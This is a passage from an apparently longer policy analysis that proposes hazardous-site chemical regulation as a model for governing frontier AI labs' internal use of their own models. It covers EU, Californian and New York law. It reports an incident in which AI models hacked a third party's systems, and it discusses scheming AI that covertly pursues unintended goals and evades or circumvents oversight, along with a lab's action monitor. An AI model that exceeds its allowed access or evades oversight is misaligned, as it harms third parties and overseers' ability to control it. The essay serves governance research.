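# Hazardous-site regulation as a model for frontier AI labs

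## How hazardous sites are regulated, and why AI labs raise the same question

Hazardous-site regulation applies to a place because of the dangerous things present there, whether or not the owner sells anything. It covers chemical plants, refineries, gas depots and some warehouses. Even if nothing has gone wrong, an operator who keeps more than a set quantity of a listed substance must notify a public authority, work out how a major accident could happen, control the work accordingly and admit inspectors. The best-known scheme is the European Union's Seveso directives, informally named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated in 1976. Britain implements them through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). In the United States, the process safety management (PSM) rule protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program (RMP)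 rule protects people outside the plant.

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of companies, known as frontier AI labs. These companies now use their own systems extensively for internal work, including building the next system, and a model can do much of this work without any customer ever using it. Rules that take effect only when a product is sold do little to regulate such a model. Hazardous-site rules apply whether or not anything is sold, so they are worth examining as a template. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the hazard of an AI model as well as a regulator can measure the amount of ammonia in a tank.

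### Sale and presence

Product-safety regulation applies when somebody puts a product on the market or supplies it to others. It does not apply to dangerous prototypes that a kettle maker tests in its own workshop, although workplace or fire law may. Hazardous-site regulation applies when a site holds at least a set amount of a listed dangerous substance, called the threshold quantity. In *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH)*, written for chemical engineers shortly before the British rules took effect, MacDonald and Varney explained that application of the European directive behind those rules depends "solely on the presence on site of the threshold quantity of dangerous substance".

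The European Union's current directive, Seveso III (*Directive 2012/18/EU*, 2012), keeps that trigger. It defines an "establishment" as the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure. The definition does not refer to customers. A dangerous substance may be a raw material, product, by-product, residue or intermediate, so a chemical that never leaves the pipework counts as much as one awaiting shipment. "Presence" also covers substances the operator expects to have and substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control. The dioxin at Seveso was not kept in stock but formed in a runaway reaction.

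American law reaches much the same result by regulating the activity, with little regard to the employer's line of business. *Process Safety Management* (2000), a booklet for employers from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines a "process" as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, including storing or moving it. The booklet lists farm-product warehousing and wholesale trade among the affected sectors.

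Seveso III leaves out military sites, radiation hazards, transport by road or rail, pipelines outside a site and most mining. MacDonald and Varney also concede that thresholds, for practical reasons, cover only the installations with the greatest hazard, and so miss some that could have a major accident.

### From Flixborough to Seveso III

In June 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England. The root cause was unplanned changes to the plant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) adds in its case study that the designers of the works had not considered that a major disaster could happen instantaneously. In response, the Health and Safety Commission set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, whose first report, in 1976, proposed a three-part strategy: identify the dangerous sites, prevent or control accidents there, and mitigate the accidents that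 still happen. The first part became law in 1982, when Britain required any site holding listed substances above certain quantities to notify the regulator.

By then events on the continent had overtaken the British plans. On 10 July 1976 an uncontrolled reaction at the ICMESA works in Meda, next to Seveso, which made the herbicide ingredient trichlorophenol, released a cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic dioxin. According to *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026), faster production and poor management of procedures contributed to the accident, and the cloud exposed thousands of people. The European Community responded in 1982 with Directive 82/501/EEC, which set two levels of duty according to the quantity of dangerous substances on site. Unlike the original British proposals, it covered the environment as well as people. The government laid the British regulations implementing it before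 Parliament on 18 December 1984 (Hansard, 1984), about two weeks after a gas release at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

Bhopal led to an amendment of the Seveso directive in 1987. Another amendment in 1988 extended it further into storage, after a fire at the Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland polluted the Rhine. The amended directive was clumsy, with more than 170 named substances in its annexes, and governments applied it unevenly. Seveso II, adopted in 1996, cut the named substances to 37 and relied more on generic categories such as "toxic" and "highly flammable", so a new substance is covered as soon as it is classified, without an amendment to the list. It also required governments to run a system of inspections and to prohibit operation where an operator's precautions were seriously deficient. COMAH carried Seveso II into British law in 1999. Seveso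 III replaced Seveso II in 2012, largely to match a new European system for classifying chemicals, and now covers more than 11,000 installations, according to the European Commission (2025).

Bhopal prompted OSHA to investigate American producers and users of methyl isocyanate, the gas released there. According to the preamble to the eventual rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the agency learned that its existing standards dealt mostly with routine or daily exposure and did not cover the precautions that prevent a large accidental release. In August 1985 a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people, and OSHA began a programme of special inspections in the chemical industry. The programme's report concluded that detailed equipment specifications would not ensure safety, partly because they tend to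 freeze technology, and recommended standards for the overall management of chemical production instead.

More explosions occurred while OSHA was preparing the rule. The preamble attributes 24 deaths to the Phillips 66 plant in Texas in October 1989 (OSHA's later booklet gives 23), 17 to an Arco Chemical plant in July 1990 and eight to an IMC plant in Louisiana in May 1991. OSHA proposed its rule in July 1990. Four months later Congress amended the Clean Air Act, requiring OSHA to issue such a standard with 14 specified elements, including written procedures for managing change and investigation of every incident that caused or could have caused a major accident. OSHA issued the final PSM rule in February 1992. The same amendments gave the Environmental Protection Agency the task that led to its RMP rule. The two rules are closely related, and OSHA acknowledges in *Process Safety Management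 and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* that companies complained of confusion about which applied to them.

These laws apply to a site before it has an accident, but legislators wrote nearly all of them after accidents elsewhere. Anyone drafting similar laws for AI would have far fewer disasters to learn from. OSHA's experience with specifications is a more encouraging precedent for a technology that changes quickly, because the agency chose to regulate how companies manage danger and left much of the engineering to them.

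### The regime in outline

Details vary between countries, but the duties fall into a rough sequence. Seveso III supplies most of the wording here.

1. The law lists the dangerous things. Seveso III uses both hazard categories and named substances; PSM names more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals and adds flammable liquids and gases.
2. The operator draws up a hazard inventory, meaning a list of the dangerous things on site with their quantities, and compares it with the thresholds. For flammables under PSM the figure is 10,000 pounds. Seveso III has two thresholds for each entry, which divide sites into a lower tier and an upper tier. Upper-tier sites hold more and owe more.
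3. A covered operator notifies the authority of who it is, which substances it holds, in what quantity and physical form, what it does with them and what lies around the site.
4. Every covered operator writes a major-accident prevention policy. An upper-tier operator also submits a safety report, in which it must demonstrate that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures against them. The authority examines the report, sends back its conclusions and may prohibit use of the site.
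5. Daily work then runs under written procedures, training and maintenance. Management of change is the duty to review and approve a change to a process before making it. Where a modification could have significant consequences for major accidents, the Seveso operator must also update its documents and inform the authority beforehand.
6. Inspectors visit at regular intervals and at other times when there is cause.
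7. Upper-tier operators prepare an internal emergency plan, and public authorities prepare one for the area outside.
8. After a major accident the operator informs the authority immediately. Governments pass the details to a common European database, which the European Environment Agency has run since January 2026, so that other sites can learn from them.

Throughout this sequence, the European Union places a general duty on the operator to take "all necessary measures" and to be able to prove at any time that it has done so. An inspector need not first show that the site is unsafe. The duty does not require zero risk. MacDonald and Varney read it as requiring each measure to be judged against the hazard it addresses, and they expected the older British test, that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, to satisfy it.

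### AI systems that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system for real work inside its own company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish it from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet operational. An internally deployed system already performs tasks and generates value, but only for the organisation that built it. Much of the concern is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test AI systems. For example, a researcher might ask an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, why a training run keeps failing. The agent reads the code, runs small experiments, finds a fault and writes the correction. A lab can run thousands of such agents at once.

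Observers disagree about how much this matters. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes both views. Some expect AI research to become fully automated, AI capabilities to accelerate rapidly, and humans to lose the ability to understand and control the results. Others regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Faster research could also bring benefits sooner, but it remains uncertain whether safety and defence work would keep pace.

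There is a case for looking at internal use however that dispute is settled, because internal systems already differ from released ones. A released model usually comes with training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and limits on use. Kwon and Casper report that company researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, whereas employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other tools. An internal system can have permission to read proprietary code, write to experimental code and launch training runs, and one AI system may call on others with little human oversight. Internal systems can also change more often. A company has to give customers stable versions of a model, but it can retrain, connect and copy an internal one continuously, so there is no obvious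 time to reassess it.

Outsiders see little of how AI labs use their systems internally, because internal systems don't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that released products do. This also limits the evidence for the differences above. Kwon and Casper rely heavily on executives' public remarks and on what internal configurations permit. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge a significant gap in information about companies' internal use. Their list of possible internal conditions is credible, but outsiders can't tell how common each one is.

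Such a system can harm people who are not its customers. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about a "scheming" AI system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, working unnoticed in the research that produces its successors. That scenario is still a projection, but a simpler case of harm to a third party has already happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in 2026 OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was a third party that had bought nothing, like the people who live beside a chemical plant.

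A fictional developer, Lab A, illustrates the difference between the triggers; all its figures are invented. Lab A has an unreleased model whose training took 3×10^25 arithmetic operations, a total known as training compute. It runs 12,000 AI agents at once with write access to its research code. It uses another 3×10^24 operations a month running AI on AI research, so ten months of this work use as much computing as the model's training did. Under a rule triggered only by supply to others, Lab A has no obligations for this model. Under a presence rule, it would have to submit a notification now, provided that the law listed something Lab A holds and set a threshold below Lab A's quantity. It is much less clear what the law should list, since the model, the agents, their permissions and the monthly computing are all candidates.

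Apollo Research notes that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But Kwon and Casper find that AI regulation as a whole has inherited the assumptions of product law, above all that risk comes from external use and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

### What developers report about their own use

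Almost all the public evidence on how much AI labs use their own models internally comes from the labs themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed figures so far. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. This is level AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates under close direction. Anthropic did not claim AL5 for any of the areas it measured.

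The company also said that an online monitor checks every action its agents take before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000, though a blocked action is not necessarily dangerous. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checking. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

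Anthropic measured all of this itself, from internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company concedes no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. A high number might alarm a regulator or impress an investor, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Comparing Anthropic with other labs is harder still. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one share for Anthropic, the company's chief executive has spoken of about 90%, and Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. These figures may not count the same thing, and a regulator can learn little from them about who decided what the code should do.

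Capability tests provide firmer but less direct evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic cautions that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

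The September figures loosely resemble a chemical operator's notification, which states how much of a substance is on site, how it is used and what controls surround it. The chemical operator must give that information to an authority that can check it, whereas Anthropic chose what to publish and could stop publishing. Anthropic does plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees, which would make some checking possible.

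### What researchers have borrowed so far

Writers on AI governance have drawn on other dangerous industries for several years, and of the ideas they have borrowed, the safety case is closest to the Seveso scheme. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The paper traces the idea to sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents in the 1960s to 1980s discredited merely following design rules. COMAH was part of the same shift. MacDonald and Varney explain that a safety report under the British regulations of 1984 mainly described the site, while from 1999 it also had to justify the operator's approach. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that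 there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

This literature also draws on chemical engineering for techniques. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the hazard-evaluation guidelines of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which American chemical engineers founded in 1985. AI developers seem to need such techniques. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that developers already publish evaluations and system cards that could feed a hazard log, a running record of hazards that need mitigation. Chemical operators have had settled industry standards for decades, and the paper identifies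 the lack of such standards in AI as a harder problem, because safety requirements would be derived from them.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to build a scheme of safety documentation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys comparisons with nuclear power, including proposals to require developers to show that risks stay below set thresholds. On internal deployment, Stix and colleagues review rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances, pesticides, experimental reactors and aircraft, drugs and medical devices. Biological agents are the closest of these to a chemical depot, since a laboratory can hold them without selling anything.

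As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a full proposal to apply Seveso or PSM to AI labs, so any account of how those rules would treat a lab is an inference from chemical law. The work on safety cases comes nearest, but it has borrowed the safety document more than the rule for when one is required. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example of a decision that a safety case informs, whereas an upper-tier chemical operator must justify itself because of what it has, or is about to have, on site.

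## What AI law attaches to now, and the alternatives proposed

Some AI law already applies to models that nobody outside the company can use. California's SB 53 covers a developer once it begins training a large enough model, whether or not it releases the model. New York's RAISE Act is very similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act grew out of product-safety law, and it is an open question whether it covers a purely internal model. All three laws require the fullest reporting only when the developer supplies a model to others.

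### The EU AI Act and "own use"

Article 2 of the Act, which sets its scope, treats AI models and AI systems differently. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do something. The Act applies to a provider that places a system on the EU market or puts one into service. For general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market.

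Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) starts from this wording. A lab that gives staff in a Paris office access to an internal agent has arguably put a system into service in this sense. The Act's definition of a system does not depend on whether the users are customers or employees.

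Pistillo finds three other routes to coverage. The first is placing a system on the market, which means supplying it for use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. EU guidance on product rules takes "commercial activity" to mean any business-related context, and the European Commission's guidelines list a general-purpose model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this route because it strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and makes it hard to distinguish from "putting into service". Second, the Act applies to "deployers" in the Union, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority, which could include a lab's European staff. Third, it applies where people in the Union use the output of a system that runs abroad, as when an American lab sends its research agents' findings to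 colleagues in Europe.

All these routes require some link to the Union. A lab could probably avoid the Act by keeping the system, its users and its output outside the Union, although the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled.

The case against coverage starts from Article 2, which never mentions putting a general-purpose model into service. The Act's definition of such models also leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Pistillo replies that, under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.) An agent needs tools and permissions before it can do research, so almost any internal model doing useful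 work would qualify. Without this reading, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models and miss the most capable ones.

Under Recital 97, however, the obligations for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, provided that the rights of natural persons are not affected. Pistillo quotes this exemption in a footnote, but it looks like the most serious obstacle to coverage, because the main argument for covering general-purpose models depends on the same recital. A lab could call its research agents an internal process, and the Commission could answer that developing next year's model is essential to next year's product. That answer is persuasive against a company that sells its models but much weaker against one that also plans to keep the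 next model in-house, so the exemption would be most useful to the most secretive labs.

### The research exemptions

Two exemptions matter for automated AI research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider has specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Lab A might say that its 12,000 agents only do research. On Pistillo's narrow reading, however, the provider must have both built and used the system for science alone, and a general-purpose model has many uses. Recital 25 keeps any other system used in research within the Act and treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research.

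The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from chemical law. REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, regulates scientific research more lightly and defines it as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research. Finding ways to use graphics processors more efficiently would count as product research, and so, presumably, would most of what Lab A's agents do.

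Both tests are open to challenge. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose is hard to pin down when a lab publishes a new learning method as science and then builds its next model around it. The wording of Article 2(6), which refers to "AI systems or AI models", also leaves room for doubt. Pistillo leaves open whether a general-purpose model inside a purpose-built research system could qualify, as Lab A would surely argue it does.

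Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as the period before any deployment, internal or external. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, places planning, pre-training and post-training in the exempt period. The memorandum itself allows that the exemption may cover only some of these stages. The training run would then be exempt, while the use of the trained model for real work would not. But a lab that moves a model gradually from trials into daily use may have no identifiable day on which it put the model into service.

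### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by the research organisation METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Act's safety requirements bind companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means. The Commission scheduled enforcement to begin in August 2026.

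Several of the Code's duties apply throughout the "entire model lifecycle". Signatories must evaluate a model when its training compute, its access to tools or its inference compute (the computing used to run a finished model) crosses certain thresholds. They may continue developing or using the model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Under the Code, the ability to automate AI research is a source of such risk. Each signatory may define its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could therefore treat internal use as lower-risk and apply lighter safeguards to it.

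Regulators receive much less information about internal models than about released ones. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which the Code describes as high-level, and reports serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. The detailed evidence goes into a Model Report, which must describe how the developer has used the model, including in developing other models, and how it intends to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office could learn more about automated AI research from this report than from the other documents. According to Kwon and Casper, however, the Model Report is due on "placing a model on the market", so regulators may see a company's general policy and eventually its serious incidents, but little about the capabilities of its internal models before an incident occurs.

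That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kwon and Casper's view that most working internal models count as placed on the market, based on the sentence in Recital 97 about building a model into a system. If those models do count, the Model Report should be due too, and much of the gap would close. The disputed recital therefore affects both whether the Act covers an internal model and how much the AI Office would learn about it.

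### Internal use in California and New York

The American state laws mention internal use by name. SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply to "large" ones, which also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk, and the commitments in it are legally binding. Kodama and Chen list the risks that SB 53 covers:

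- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities
- autonomous cyberattacks
- AI systems committing crimes such as murder or extortion on their own
- AI systems evading the control of their developers or users

SB 53 and RAISE define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and both tie the public transparency report to that event. But Colorado's AI Act defines deployment as use, and Stix and colleagues suggest that this wording could cover use inside a company.

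SB 53 and RAISE cover internal use in separate provisions. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Incident reports must note any connection with internal use. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

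Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with an office of the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California relies on officials knowing which companies are covered. New York's law, RAISE, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it lacks the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53.

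The registration requirement is the closest thing in these laws to the notification that chemical operators make under Seveso III. But chemical operators must also state what substances they hold and in what quantity, whereas Kwon and Casper note that a New York registration identifies developers without revealing which internal systems they run.

### Three gaps, tested on the text

Kwon and Casper examined these laws, as they stood in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. They identified three gaps. The scope of the laws is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points although internal systems keep changing, and regulators can't see what happens inside the companies.

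Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the scope of the state laws is that neither defines "extensively", which could refer to how long a model has been in use, how many people use it or how far the company relies on it. The complaint is sound, but it applies more narrowly than they imply. "Extensively" qualifies the duty to review assessments before internal use. The quarterly reporting provision, as Kodama and Chen quote it, refers to catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" without that qualifier. A developer could delay its review by claiming that use was not yet extensive, but the same argument would not obviously excuse it from the quarterly summary.

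The revenue condition may be a larger gap. A lab that is funded by investors and sells nothing could train a model with well over 10^26 operations and still not be a "large" developer, so it would not have to produce a framework or quarterly summaries. The rest of the California law does not depend on sales.

The federal bill would require covered developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it forbids only non-compliant deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill would have no enforcement mechanism for a system that never leaves the developer's custody.

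Every text has trouble with systems that change after they are assessed. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although each change looked immaterial by the company's own criteria. SB 53 and RAISE let the developer set those criteria and require only that it describe them in its framework. The Code of Practice ties reassessment to events, such as the addition of tools or inference compute, but it still depends on the provider having "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety justification no longer holds. Seveso III partly shares this weakness because the operator is the first to judge whether a modification is significant, but a chemical operator makes that judgment knowing that an inspector will visit.

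Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator needs to know a developer's training compute and use of its models to establish jurisdiction, but can't compel that information until it has jurisdiction. New York's register solves this problem for companies that register honestly. The quarterly summaries provide regular information about internal use, but they don't include the underlying test data, and neither state has a mechanism for checking them. Otherwise, officials depend on incident reports and on employees willing to speak up. SB 53 protects staff who manage catastrophic risk when they report a serious danger, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of the statute.

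These laws give odd results for Lab A, whose figures are all invented. Its unreleased model took 3×10^25 operations to train, three times the European threshold and less than a third of the Californian one. In California, this model would create no duties for Lab A, and the 12,000 agents would not change that, because the threshold measures training compute. In Europe, the model would exceed the threshold, but Lab A's duties would depend on whether some of its staff or research output were in the Union and on how Recital 97 is read. If Lab A began training a successor with 2×10^26 operations, it would immediately become a frontier developer in California, but it would be a large frontier developer only if its revenue had also passed $500 million.

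### Attaching duties to what a system does, or to the company

Kwon and Casper offer several remedies without choosing among them. One would base legal duties on a system's function, covering any system that a company relies on for consequential work, that has access to sensitive infrastructure, or that runs with reduced safeguards. This tracks the danger well, but a regulator would have to take the company's word for how it uses the system. Another is a fixed limit, such as a cap on the total inference compute a model may use before its developer must comply. That would be easier to verify and harder to game, but it would sometimes miss the real risk. If the cap were 10^25 operations, an invented figure, and Lab A used 3×10^24 operations a month, it would reach the limit in the fourth month of its research programme.

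Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a more thorough change: attaching duties to large AI developers as companies rather than to their models. Their sample clause defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research is work aimed at broadly capable models that match or exceed typical human cognition. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on computing. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

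Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's danger, and that some dangers don't belong to any one model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, though none would cross a compute threshold alone. In another of their examples, a company has a highly autonomous model with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each may be tolerable separately but hazardous if they interact.

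They compare banks with drug makers. A medicine does not usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve the product. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, and so is a chemical plant, where maintenance can deteriorate while the tank stays the same.

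A company trigger would also avoid two practical problems. If the law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A law about models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and combine them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require each covered company to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in systems it is training, storing or deploying, including models it never releases. The company might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, however it described that decision.

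The proposal has weaknesses, some of which its proponents raise themselves. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but American law already has tests of common control for such cases, and evasion by one of the five to ten American firms at the frontier would be conspicuous. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a spending threshold would miss. They admit they have no very good answer. They say strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be needed, but warn that such rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination.

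The proposal also leaves the content of the duties open. At the light end, a company would only have to disclose its riskiest activities. At the strict end, it would face a regime like that for nuclear power stations, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearance for staff. Duties triggered at the company level can therefore include site rules, as the strictest version does.

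### How other laws treat danger before sale

Stix and colleagues looked to other industries for precedents, and chose cases for detailed study partly because a regulator already oversees use before marketing in those cases. Their review can therefore show what forms such oversight takes, but not how common it is.

Dangerous pathogens are the clearest case. In the United States, an organisation must obtain a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services before it possesses or uses certain agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. It submits a biosafety plan, an incident response plan and a security plan that covers inventory control, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. Universities and companies have the same duty, whatever the purpose of their work.

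The rules for new chemicals are more lenient towards research. A manufacturer must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before commercial production, but not if it makes only small quantities for research, meaning no more than the research reasonably needs. It must still review what it knows of the health risks and inform everyone who may be exposed, including its employees. A company that wants to try a new chemical on a few customers must convince the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state in advance the maximum quantity and number of people exposed. For new pesticides, the EPA issues experimental permits after considering earlier toxicity tests.

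Test aircraft need a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which limits them to a stated purpose and area and keeps them away from densely populated places. Research reactors go through much the same process as commercial ones, with a safety analysis before construction, another before operation, and a physical security plan. Stix and colleagues list drugs but do not analyse them, but Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

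The reactor rules include a test relevant to the EU's unresolved question about research. A reactor used for both research and commerce needs a commercial licence if more than half of the annual cost of owning and operating it goes to commercial purposes other than research. The AI Act has no comparable threshold for a system used for both science and product development. Such a rule could be crude, and labs would classify their costs in their own favour, but an inspector could at least check the accounts.

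Permits for test flights, pesticide trials and test marketing cover a stage on the way to a product, and regulators set their limits expecting that stage to end. An AI lab may use an internal model for as long as it is useful and then replace it with another. Pathogen registration and reactor licensing are better precedents for internal AI, because the duties last as long as the laboratory holds the pathogen or the operator runs the reactor. Stix and colleagues left reactors and aircraft out of their main analysis because harm from them is usually more localised than harm from a pathogen or a toxic chemical. That is a fair reason when choosing the closest parallel to AI's possible harms, but a weaker one when looking for a way to regulate a site.

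They address their own recommendations to AI companies, but say this reflects the limited scope of their report and not a view on who should act. They recommend that each company decide which staff and which AI systems may use an internal model, and for what purposes. This idea was partly inspired by the cap on the number of people exposed in test marketing.

### Model, company and site compared

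The proposals and precedents use different triggers, and each leaves something out.

| What triggers the duties | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply to others | Public transparency reports under SB 53 and RAISE | Models that reach outside users | Models kept for the developer's own use |
| A property of the model | 10^26 training operations in SB 53 | Very large models, released or not | Many small models working together; new tools and permissions; careless company practices |
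| The size of the company | More than $1 billion a year on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest | Everything risky that the largest developers do | Small developers; anyone who buys or steals a powerful model |
| What is present at a site | Seveso III; American registration for pathogens | Any holder, whatever its size or commercial plans | Dangers that the law has not listed or cannot measure; activity spread over many places |

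SB 53 already combines the first three triggers. A developer is covered because of its model, its revenue determines the extent of its obligations, and releasing a model triggers the public report. Combining company and site triggers would be new for AI. Neither Ball and Ramakrishnan nor Stix and colleagues develop such a combination, but their material suggests two ways to build one.

In one version, the triggers would work in sequence. Every company above a spending threshold would register and declare which powerful models it held, where they ran and what they had access to. Heavier duties, such as a safety report, would apply only where something on the list exceeded its threshold quantity. If Lab A spent $1.5 billion a year on research (another invented figure), it would have to register and file an inventory. The full duties might apply to the computing environment where 12,000 agents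 can change its research code, but not to an office where a small model sorts mail. The sequence would also help with the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. Companies already record research spending in their accounts, so an official could identify which companies to question without first knowing anything about their models.

In the other version, either trigger would be enough. A start-up that spent very little but obtained a copy of Lab A's model would have to notify the authority because it held the model. This would reduce the under-inclusion that troubles Ball and Ramakrishnan, but it would also regulate possession, which they warn endangers liberty. A high threshold would limit that danger, as it does in chemical law, which doesn't require notification for a bottle of bleach.

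Both versions need a definition of the site, which is harder to write for AI than for ammonia. A company can copy a model to another data centre, often one it doesn't own, and agents running in one place can change code stored in another. Seveso III defines an establishment by its location and the operator's control. For AI, control would have to count for more, so a "site" might mean all the computers on which one operator runs a listed model, wherever they are. The company rule would then guard against evasion. If Lab A split its agents among four subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold, the four could be treated as a single operator under the tests of common control already used in banking law.

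## Deciding which labs are covered: inventories and thresholds

A site-based rule needs a list of dangerous things and an amount of each at which the law starts to apply. Annex I of Seveso III provides both for chemicals. Much of its design would suit AI labs, including how it handles missing information, but its method of adding different dangers together would work less well for them.

### Categories, names and two columns

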